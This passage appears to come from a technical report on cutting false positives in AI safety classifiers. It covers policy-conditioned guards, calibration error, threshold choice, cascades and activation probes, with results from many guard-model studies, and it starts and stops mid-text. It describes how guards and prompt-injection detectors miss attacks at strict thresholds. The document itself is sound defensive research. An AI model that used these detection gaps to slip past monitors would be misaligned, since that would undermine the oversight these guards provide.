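OpenAI has confirmed in general terms that it uses the reports. Vaughan quotes an April reply on the issue tracker, "This will help us tune our classifier." An OpenAI help page adds that feedback on a single answer helps to improve its systems but doesn't immediately lift extra checks on an account. The company's documentation doesn't explain who verifies the reports, whether they become training examples or which harmful examples accompany them, and it gives no FPR or recall before and after any change. The complaints continued, and in August Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, still called false flags an ongoing problem. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers a separate set of safeguards for developers who use its models directly, and in late November it still described them as being calibrated.

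The clearest documented correction concerns another part of Codex, a reviewer model that checks the coding agent's proposed actions. On 9 July, OpenAI changed the reviewer's instructions, and it began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later. Users' reports probably helped to expose the fault, but the fix involved no new training data.

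The other complaints would be difficult to turn into training data. Extra checks can depend on an account's recent activity as well as the current request, and they may then apply to every request, even those unrelated to security. If a user reports a delayed request about web page styling, an earlier conversation may have caused the checks. Labelling the styling request as harmless would then teach the classifier nothing about that conversation.

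In some reports, the correct label is disputed. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a user describes losing an account in June after scanning their team's own app for vulnerabilities. OpenAI rejected the appeal. An outsider can't check whether the team owned the system it scanned. If OpenAI trains on the outcomes of appeals, this case would be labeled harmful.

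## Giving the classifier a written policy at the time of use

Retraining a guard on new labels takes time, and the developer can't be sure what else will change. A policy-conditioned guard takes the operator's written policy as input along with the text it classifies, so the operator can correct a false positive by editing the policy. Operators who define harm differently can also use the same guard with different policies.

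### What the prompt contains

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a typical arrangement. The operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the text to be judged in the user's message. The guide recommends four parts for the policy:

- instructions on what to do and how to answer;
- definitions of the key terms;
- criteria for what violates the policy and what is safe;
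- four to six short examples close to the boundary, some violating and some safe.

The model first reasons about the policy in a channel that users don't see. It then answers in the format the operator asked for, such as a single digit or the number of the broken rule with a short explanation.

To reduce false positives, the guide also advises operators to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes priority in a conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. One sample policy, on dangerous activities among teenagers, contains what amounts to a matched pair. Asking where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, is allowed, but asking where to buy it for an online overdose challenge is not.

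### An exclusion and its limits

Suppose a motoring magazine runs an assistant with this invented policy:

> Flag any text that requests or gives help with stealing a vehicle.
> Do not flag news reporting about vehicle theft or advice on protecting a vehicle.

Without the exclusion in the second line, a guard might flag a question from an owner who asks how thieves copy a key's radio signal and how to stop them. A developer using hard negatives would write many such questions, label them harmless and retrain the guard. The exclusion makes the same correction in one line, but only if the guard correctly applies it to the owner's question. Unlike retraining, an exclusion doesn't change the weights that link the word "thieves" to harm, so a guard that relies heavily on the word may still flag the question.

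An exclusion can also let harm through if the guard reads it too broadly. Someone could ask for each step of copying a neighbour's key signal "for a news article". The operator can prevent this with a third line:

> These exceptions do not cover instructions that someone could follow to steal a vehicle.

| Prompt | First line only | With exclusions, read broadly | With the limit added |
|---|---|---|---|
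| An owner asks how to stop signal copying | May be flagged | Passes | Passes |
| Someone asks how to copy a stranger's key signal | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Someone asks for the same steps "for a news article" | Flagged | May pass | Flagged |

How much recall an exclusion loses depends on how many users give it as an excuse for harmful requests. In the first section's example of a million prompts, suppose that 2,000 of the 9,990 false positives concern news, and that in 40 of the 900 harmful prompts the guard catches, the user claims the request is for a news story. An exclusion that lets both groups through lowers the FPR from 1.0% to 0.8% and recall from 90% to 86%.

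OpenAI's sample policy limits its exclusions. It allows news reporting only "without replicable detail", and it counts instructions for piercing an ear as a violation even when they are presented as safety advice. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for judging the behaviour of AI agents, addresses the related risk that the text being judged might contain false rules. The guard receives the policy as a trusted instruction and the record of the agent's behaviour in a separate section marked as untrusted.

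### From editable categories to guards trained on policies

Llama Guard already had an editable policy in 2023, since an operator can remove a category from the guidelines in its prompt or write a new one without retraining. Not every later guard allows this. *OwlSight* (2026), a study of systems that monitor models' written reasoning, needed each guard to apply the study's own criteria. Llama Guard 4 could take a criterion as a custom category, and ShieldGemma could take one as a guideline in its standard prompt. Qwen3Guard has fixed categories, so the study could use only that guard's general verdict.

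A guard that accepts a written policy won't necessarily follow it. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes guards trained on user-defined policies and compares them with a version of Qwen3-4B, a small general model, trained only on ordinary safety data. Learning one definition of harm did little to help this model apply others. Its F1 rose from 41.0 to 79.6 on WildGuard's test, but only from 26.7 to 33.3 on DynaBench, the paper's own test of custom policies.

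OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It trained them from its general gpt-oss models to apply a policy given in the prompt. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) compares them with the original models, GPT-5 and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version. In OpenAI's own test, the prompt contains several policies, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference labels for all of them.

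| Model | Correct on all policies | F1 on OpenAI's moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The measure is strict, so a score below 50% can still reflect high accuracy on each policy. If each prompt contained ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean that the model was right about 93% of the time on each policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were. It also gives no false positive rate or recall, so the table can't show whether the training reduced false positives, false negatives or both.

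### Deleting, reordering and rewording rules

Deleting a rule directly tests whether a guard follows its policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke a rule, removed only that rule from the policy and ran the guards again. The texts were now allowed, so any flag was a false positive. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe for 64% of the texts, or 82% when it reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard did so for only 36%, although it was the one trained on custom policies.

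When the team removed every rule, the same models passed almost everything, so they were evidently using the policy. But when other prohibitions remained, the models often kept flagging a text that broke none of them. An operator who deletes a rule to stop false positives may therefore see many of them continue. Shuffling the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% but did not affect Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

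Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how much the wording of a policy affects verdicts. They used general models to judge records of AI agents' actions, so the results may not carry over exactly to guards that read chat. For each record, the team rewrote a standard policy without changing its meaning, and three people had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. One kind of rewrite moved the exceptions from inside the rules to a separate section at the start, and another only rearranged the sentences. The team also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations".

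| Judge | Verdicts changed by moving exceptions | Verdicts changed by rearranging sentences | Verdicts changed by the lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.7% | 1.3% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4% | 3.5% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.1% | 1.2% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.6% | 10.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8% | 0.0% | 59.0% |

The figures for the two rewrites subtract the changes that occur when a judge receives the same prompt again, which is why one is negative. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, was no less consistent when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. Operators who use smaller models to save money are more likely to see results change because of incidental differences in wording.

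Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, so softer wording works much like a higher threshold. Weng and colleagues don't report how many of these verdicts had been false positives, and an operator who softens a whole policy should therefore expect to miss more harm too. The percentages would probably be lower on typical records, because the team drew half of its main sample from ambiguous cases, which make up only about a tenth of the benchmark.

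Adding irrelevant text, in the form of version numbers and notes about review committees, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The judge with the highest rate, GPT-5.4 mini, changed 6.8% of its verdicts even when the prompt stayed the same.

### CourtGuard

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its policies in a searchable collection instead of putting them all in the prompt. The system needs no training of its own, can use different language models, and judges an answer in four steps.

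1. Software splits the policy documents into passages and retrieves those closest in meaning to the answer.
2. One copy of the model argues that the answer breaks the policy or could cause real harm. Another argues that it complies, pointing to exemptions such as research or education.
3. They normally exchange arguments for two rounds.
4. A judge rates the breach of policy and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and 2 or 3 means safe.

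The team tested it on answers produced by nine methods, most of them jailbreak attacks. Three people had labelled the answers according to the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The false positive rates below are one minus the specificity, which is the share of harmless answers that a guard passes.

| Guard | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning without a policy | 78.6% | 21.0% |
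| CourtGuard with gpt-oss-20b | 95.7% | 11.5% |
| CourtGuard with Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 90.1% | 6.9% |
| WildGuard | 94.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 78.8% | 16.6% |

With gpt-oss-20b, CourtGuard nearly halves the false positive rate of the same model without a policy and also catches more harm, which moving the threshold alone would not do. But CourtGuard adds both a policy and a debate, so this comparison can't separate their effects. gpt-oss-safeguard reads the text once, without a debate, and reaches the same F1 of 0.90, which suggests that the policy accounts for much of the gain. Both systems also had the policy that the annotators used, while WildGuard had learned a different definition of harm.

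In another experiment, the team changed only the documents. Adding OpenAI's usage policies to the MLCommons policy raised accuracy with gpt-oss-20b from 84.0% to 88.7% on JailJudge, a set of 300 conversations, and from 86.7% to 87.6% on 450 examples from WildGuard's test. With Llama 3 70B, the MLCommons policy alone was slightly worse on both sets than a baseline without retrieval. The team reports only accuracy and F1 for this experiment, so the effect on false positives is unknown.

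The choice of policy may also explain why reported ToxicChat scores for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b differ so much. OpenAI reports an F1 of 79.9 with a short policy written for that test, while Suleymanov and colleagues report 32 with a prompt based on the MLCommons categories. The policy is probably not the only cause, because Suleymanov and colleagues used a sample of 270 conversations and may have judged a different part of each one than OpenAI did.

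### Policies absent from training

To test CourtGuard on an unfamiliar task, the team replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard each classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, and plain gpt-oss-20b classified 86 correctly. The four-edit difference could easily be chance. On 33 privacy and copyright cases, a legal expert agreed with 93.9% of CourtGuard's verdicts, but reading the system's reasoning may have encouraged the expert to agree.

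Results vary more on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether AI agents on websites follow given rules. The guard in *LPG* was trained on many policies, but not on this benchmark.

| Model | F1 on PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.5 |
| DynaGuard, 4 billion parameters | 77.0 |
| LPG, 4 billion parameters | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 |

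LPG and DynaGuard scored far higher than Qwen3-4B, so training on varied policies helped a small model apply new ones. But GPT-4o, a much larger general model without this training, scored ten points higher still. LPG also scored 96.9 on held-out examples from one of its training collections, so a guard's score on familiar policies is a poor predictor of how well it will handle a new one.

### Latency and long policies

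Writing out its reasoning about a policy slows a classifier down. In tests by Li and colleagues on a single GPU, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.24 seconds per text when it answered directly and 8.4 seconds when it reasoned first. LPG took 0.75 seconds. It replaces the written reasoning with ten internal steps, four for the user's intent and six for the relevant rules, much as LR-Guard does for fixed categories.

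OpenAI's early tests suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it can give reasonable answers with about 10,000. Adding more policies to the prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. HaloGuard's constitution has 2,940 subcategories, which would take nearly 30,000 tokens at only ten tokens each. A developer can still cover every entry in such a document by generating training data from it, because the guard never has to read the whole document at once.

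*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a way to use many policies without a long prompt. The guard first finds the relevant policy in a branching tree, then classifies the text using that policy alone. It classified 93.7% of 7,033 test cases correctly, and the two steps together took 0.24 seconds on average. It selected the correct branch 93.1% of the time. When it selects the wrong branch, an exclusion written in the correct branch has no effect.

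### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports a very large fall in false positives after fine-tuning. Chen tested a model with 322 million parameters on Chinese questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime, before and after training it on questions from the same collection. Before fine-tuning ("zero-shot"), the model received only a general instruction to check for violations.

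| Classifier | Harmless questions flagged, of 238 | Recall on 369 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 85 (35.71%) | 84.55% |
| Same model after training | 1 (0.42%) | 98.37% |
| Word-frequency classifier, trained for the task | 14 (5.88%) | 96.21% |

With so few harmless questions, the true rate after training could be as high as 2.3%, which would still be a very large improvement. The more serious doubt is how far the comparison applies to policy-conditioned guards. The zero-shot model is about a sixtieth of the size of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and Chen did not test a written exclusion for legal questions. The test may also be easy for any model trained on similar questions, since a classifier that only counts words did nearly as well.

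Larger tests also favour fine-tuning when the developer has enough examples, but by a smaller margin. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though it gives no figures. Anthropic's fine-tuned classifiers also beat its prompted ones, though the prompt omitted the constitution. Of the guards Karne tested as released, gpt-oss-safeguard caught the most indirect requests that Gemma answers. A fine-tuned Qwen3Guard caught more on a held-out subset, but with more false positives on XSTest.

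OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends policy-reading models when a subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, when developers have too few examples to train on, or when speed matters less than good, explainable labels. A written policy is also easier to undo than training, because it doesn't change the model. After Chen's model was trained only on compliance questions, its false positive rate on a general Chinese safety test rose from 24.7% to 27.0%. Adding 458 general safety questions to the training data lowered that rate to 19.8%, and the model still had one false positive on the compliance questions.

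## Calibrating scores and choosing thresholds

An operator can also cut false positives by raising the threshold, without changing the guard or its policy. To choose a good threshold, the operator needs to know how the guard's scores relate to actual harm. If a guard is well calibrated, about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 are harmful. Few guards are close to well calibrated, and each round of training can shift the scores.

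### Expected calibration error

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration in nine guards on 12 public test sets. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a guard's confidence in its verdicts with how often those verdicts are right. Confidence is the score itself when the verdict is "unsafe", and 1 minus the score when it is "safe". The verdicts are sorted by confidence into bins of equal width, and then

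ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|, summed over the bins m

where n_m is the number of verdicts in the bin, N is the total, acc_m is the share of the bin's verdicts that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose a guard's 100 verdicts fall into two bins.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.09 |
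| 0.6–0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 24 (60%) | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.11. A low ECE does not make a guard useful. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, a guard that scores every text 0.001 has an ECE of zero but catches no harmful texts.

Calibration also depends on how common harmful texts are. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the text is harmful. In the first section's example, harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one. If the texts are otherwise similar, the odds fall to 9 to 999, and a prompt that scores 0.9 has only about a 0.9% chance of being harmful.

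None of the nine guards had an average ECE below 10%. WildGuard had the lowest on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. The guards were usually too confident, and Llama Guard and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on one test set with more than 90% confidence. An accurate guard can also be poorly calibrated. On prompts that used jailbreak techniques, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9%. Its ECE on answers to such prompts ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%, depending on which assistant wrote the answers.

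### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. Let z be the guard's raw output for "unsafe" minus its raw output for "safe". The scaled score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

where T, the temperature, is a positive number. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest logistic loss on labelled texts kept out of training. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, a text with z = 3 moves from 0.95 to 0.82, and one with z = −1 moves from 0.27 to 0.38.

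Neither text's verdict changes at a threshold of 0.5, because a score of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0 and dividing z by a positive number never changes its sign. Verdicts can change at other thresholds. For example, the first text scores above 0.9 before scaling and below it afterwards. But an operator could get the same verdicts without scaling by raising the threshold, since a threshold of 0.9 after scaling with T = 2 flags exactly the same texts as a threshold of 0.988 before. Scaling preserves the order of the texts, so it cannot improve recall at a given FPR.

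Choosing a temperature also requires suitable data. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's T on XSTest and applied it to the other test sets, which changed the average ECE on prompts by at most 2.2 points. MD-Judge's ECE on answers worsened from 11.4% to 14.5%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a newer guard that judges text and images without writing out its reasoning. It needed less correction, with an ECE of 4.3% that a single temperature reduced to 1.5%.

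### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration corrects a guard's leaning towards one verdict without labelled data. It estimates the leaning by giving the guard an input with no content, such as a single space. If z is the guard's raw output for an input and z₀ is its raw output for the blank one, the corrected output is z − z₀. Subtracting z₀ shifts every raw output by the same amount instead of rescaling it, so it can change verdicts. This is equivalent to setting the cut-off on the uncorrected scores to the probability of harm that the guard gives the blank input.

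The correction can lower the cut-off sharply. WildGuard assigns a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction it flags any prompt whose uncorrected probability of harm is above 0.5%. For Llama Guard 2, the cut-off falls to 1.1%.

| Test set | Llama Guard 2, before | Llama Guard 2, after | WildGuard, before | WildGuard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 13.7% | 39.4% | 33.8% | 58.7% |
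| ToxicChat | 15.9% | 22.8% | 19.8% | 39.0% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 26.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench | 30.3% | 14.8% | 6.3% | 0.1% |

The last two sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flags nearly everything does well on them. Most prompts in the first two are harmless, and the correction made both guards worse on those sets. Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts because it gave most guards, though not WildGuard, their lowest average ECE. Those averages include the sets with only harmful prompts, so they are a poor guide for an operator whose traffic is almost all harmless.

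The strict version of Aegis-Guard has the opposite bias. It assigns a blank prompt a 71% probability of being harmful, so the correction raises its cut-off. This lowered its ECE from 20.5% to 9.5% on ToxicChat but increased it from 50.5% to 58.7% on HarmBench.

### Scores that leave no room for a threshold

Some guards give almost every text a score close to 0 or 1. Suppose 3% of harmless texts score exactly 1. A threshold of 1 flags all of them, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so the operator cannot choose an FPR of 1%.

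Guards that write out their reasoning are prone to this. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from GuardReasoner-VL, the version of GuardReasoner that handles images, were at 0 or 1. At an FPR of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. To see how this happens, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a version of Llama 3 on GuardReasoner's data, stopped it at each point in its reasoning and recorded its score. For harmless texts that it eventually flagged, the score climbed steadily as the reasoning went on. In one example from a model without this training, a harmless prompt's score rose from 9% to 99%.

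At its default threshold, the trained model with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful texts and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. Limiting the FPR to 5% cut recall to 46.0%, and limiting it to 1% cut recall to 13.8%. Without reasoning, the same model had 40.0% recall at a 1% FPR, although its overall accuracy was lower. Telling a reasoning model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped, but models that answered directly still did better at a 1% FPR. However, one reasoning guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught the most indirect requests in Karne's comparison at a 1% FPR.

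### Rules for choosing a threshold

The most direct rule is to set a limit on the false positive rate (FPR) and maximise recall within it, as Anthropic's team did. The operator scores a sample of harmless traffic and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the share flagged within the limit.

A small sample cannot support a strict limit. If a threshold really flags more than 1% of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of m independent prompts is less than 0.99^m. This drops below 5% at m = 299, so an operator who wants 95% confidence in a 1% limit needs at least 299 harmless prompts. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives the general formula, which applies to guards as well as to factory inspection:

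m = ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the FPR limit and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. A limit of 0.1% needs 2,995 prompts. With so few, the threshold has to sit above every score in the sample, which usually puts the true FPR far below the limit and wastes recall. A larger sample allows a lower threshold.

Guards that score each category of harm separately, as OpenAI's moderation classifier does, can have a threshold for each category. But ten categories with an FPR of 1% each could together flag up to 10% of harmless texts, so the operator has to divide one overall FPR limit among the categories.

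If the scores are well calibrated on real traffic, the operator can work out each threshold from the cost of errors. Flagging a text is worthwhile when its probability of harm times the cost of a miss exceeds its probability of being harmless times the cost of a false flag. The threshold is therefore

t = F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false flag and M the cost of a miss. If missing a request for weapons instructions is 99 times as bad as a false flag, t is 0.01. If missing an insult is only as bad as a false flag, t is 0.5.

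Another common rule picks the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is recall minus the FPR. This gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of FPR. Among the first section's million prompts, one point of recall is ten harmful prompts and one point of FPR is 9,990 harmless ones. The rule therefore suits balanced test sets much better than chat traffic.

### Requiring zero misses

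A cautious operator might instead set the threshold at the lowest score among the harmful texts in a test set, so that the guard misses none of them. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, compared this rule with the Youden index. They trained three classifiers on Aegis 2.0 and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups. The error counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

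| Classifier | Harmful missed, Youden | Harmless flagged, Youden | Harmful missed, zero-miss rule | Harmless flagged, zero-miss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14 | 6 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

For BERT, catching the last 14 harmful texts meant flagging 53 more harmless ones. The rule added no false positives for Llama, which separated the two groups almost perfectly. Because the threshold depends on a single text, one harmless text mislabeled as harmful could lower it for all texts.

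The guarantee also covers only the test set. By the same reasoning as for the 299 prompts, a threshold set on 100 harmful texts could still miss about 3% of similar ones. Kezins and colleagues looked for such gaps mathematically. They recorded each classifier's internal state just before its final step on thousands of harmful texts and drew a multidimensional box around those states. The final step is a weighted sum, which is always lowest at a corner of the box, so they could calculate the lowest possible score within the box exactly.

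For all three classifiers, that score was below the threshold under both rules. This alone does not prove that the classifiers miss real harm, because a corner of the box may not correspond to any text. But the team also checked the harmful texts used to build the boxes and found some with scores between 0.002 and 0.070, below even the lowest zero-miss threshold of 0.13.

### What a lower false positive rate costs

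*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports the recall of a prompt injection detector at four false positive rates. The table applies those rates to a million prompts, 1,000 of which contain attacks.

| FPR | Recall | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 52 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 122 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 347 | 999 | 40% |
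| 0.05% | 47.5% | 525 | 500 | 49% |

Each further cut in the false positive rate spares fewer harmless prompts for every extra attack missed. Going from 1% to 0.5% spares about 71, going from 0.5% to 0.1% spares about 18, and the last step spares fewer than three. An operator who blocks prompts automatically might accept the second step but would need a strong reason to take the third.

These figures are slightly optimistic because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. They acknowledge that they should have used separate data. The last row is also imprecise, because the test set has about 24,000 texts and an FPR of 0.05% means at most a dozen false positives.

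Other detectors did much worse at low FPRs. Meta's PromptGuard needed a threshold of 0.99988 to bring its FPR down to about 1%, which left it with only 12.8% recall. PIGuard had 20.4% recall at the same FPR, even though PromptGuard had the larger area under the ROC curve (0.874 against 0.765). The area averages recall over every possible FPR, including rates that no operator would accept.

### Setting thresholds again after training

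Training can improve a guard's ranking overall and still make it worse at a strict threshold. *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers*, from the security company Zenity Labs, describes fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2, Meta's successor to PromptGuard, on attacks alone. The method moves the detector's internal representations of attacks it missed closer to those of attacks it caught. Detection rose from about 30% to 99.2% on attacks like those in the training data, and the new version had the largest area under the ROC curve of the models compared.

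But harmless inputs also began to score extremely high, so keeping the FPR low required extreme thresholds. At an FPR of 0.1%, a detector from ProtectAI did better. Zenity Labs describes the problem as a loss of calibration, but temperature scaling would not fix it, because some harmless texts now rank above many attacks and scaling does not change the order. The training data contained no harmless texts to hold their scores down, the reverse of the problem with fine-tuning only on harmless examples.

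A threshold can also stop giving the intended FPR even when the ranking barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that take an assistant's internal state as input. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the assistant with a newer version and kept the same classifier and threshold. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

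In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the one case where it fell, recall dropped from 74% to 37%. The area under the ROC curve never changed by more than 0.006, so an operator who monitored only that figure would have missed these changes. Resetting the threshold using the new version's scores on stored harmless prompts brought the FPR back to about 1% in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result, without requiring new labels.

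Retraining a guard changes its scores too, so the operator has to choose a new threshold after every training run, as Karne did. The harmless sample should look like current traffic. Shire and Kim cite another study in which resetting a threshold restored the FPR only when the harmless texts came from the same population as the original ones. The sample also has to stay out of the training data, because a guard tends to give lower scores to harmless texts it has trained on, and a threshold set on those would be too low for new texts. A developer who turns false positives from the sample into hard negatives therefore needs a fresh sample to set the next threshold.

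## Review in several stages

Adding a second classifier often gives an operator a better trade-off between false positives and missed harmful texts than raising the first classifier's threshold. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens every text, and one that uses more compute examines only the texts the first one flagged. The system blocks a text only if both flag it.

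### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose the screener flags 5% of harmless texts and 98% of harmful ones, and the second classifier confirms 10% of the flagged harmless texts and 95% of the flagged harmful ones. The final FPR is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, and the final recall is 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. For the million prompts in the first section, this gives the following counts.

| | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
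|---|---|---|
| The assistant receives | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| The screener flags | 49,950 | 980 |
| The second classifier confirms | 4,995 | 931 |

The second classifier reads only 50,930 prompts, or 5.1% of the total. If it uses ten times as much computing per prompt as the screener, the cascade uses about 1.5 times as much as the screener alone, compared with ten times for running the second classifier on every prompt. Operators set the screener's threshold low because a false positive at this stage only adds some computing, while no later stage sees the 20 harmful prompts that the screener passed.

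The 10% confirmation rate is the hardest to achieve, because it applies to harmless texts that the screener has already wrongly flagged. Suppose the second classifier, used alone, would flag 1% of all harmless texts. If its errors were unrelated to the screener's, it would confirm 1% of the false flags, and the final FPR would be 0.05%. If all its errors fell on texts that the screener had also flagged, it would confirm 20% of the false flags, and the final FPR would be 1%. The screener would then save money but remove none of the second classifier's false positives.

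The second classifier needs something the screener lacks, such as the assistant's answer, a written policy or a better understanding of the subject. Running the same guard again with a higher threshold gives the same verdicts as using that threshold from the start. An operator could screen with the smaller HaloGuard and confirm with the larger one, but both were trained on the same corpus and probably make many of the same errors.

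### Flagging when either monitor fires

Operators also do the opposite and flag a text when either of two monitors flags it. This catches more harmful texts but can also produce more false positives. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless texts, together they flag between 1% (if they make the same mistakes) and 2% (if their mistakes never overlap).

Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors on the 344 harmful requests that Gemma answers only in softer wording. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 requests, while the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 requests when allowed the same false positive rate. The difference of eight requests means little, because gpt-oss-safeguard changed its verdict on 17% to 25% of requests from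 one run to the next. Karne had to take the majority verdict of three runs.

When Karne held each pair to a joint FPR of 1%, the best pair missed 163 requests, and no pair did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven monitors together missed 184. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, averaging the two monitors' rankings worked better than flagging a request when either monitor fired, and the pair then missed 133. No other pair beat the best single monitor this way.

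The same figures are more encouraging for a cascade. If two monitors each flag 1% of ordinary prompts and at least one of them flags 1.8%, both flag only about 0.2%. Karne did not test a rule that requires both to flag a prompt, but the published counts imply that WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard would both catch roughly 120 of the 344 requests. WildGuard alone catches about as many, but at an FPR of 0.5%. Overlapping misses make the either-fires rule less useful, but they hurt a cascade less, because a text that both monitors miss counts as only one lost detection.

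### From separate classifiers to one that reads the whole exchange

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, use a cascade to protect Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The first was their own version of the earlier design, in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer without the prompt. Because some harmful answers look harmless on their own, the team replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then repeatedly checks the answer together with the prompt as Claude writes it.

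The exchange classifier needed no special training. The team gave their existing prompt classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answers as well as the prompts. The system cost 50% more to run than the earlier one because a larger model now had to read the answers.

To reduce compute, the team put a smaller exchange classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, in front of it. The small classifier passed about 10% of traffic on to the main classifier. This two-stage system used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, but part of the saving came from updating the main classifier, which alone had cut its compute to a third. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it read all the traffic.

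### A probe on Claude's internal activations

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which, like the classifiers Shire and Kim studied, takes another model's internal state, or activations, as input. Claude computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier.

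The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages the result over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag. Let z_t be this average after t tokens. Training minimises

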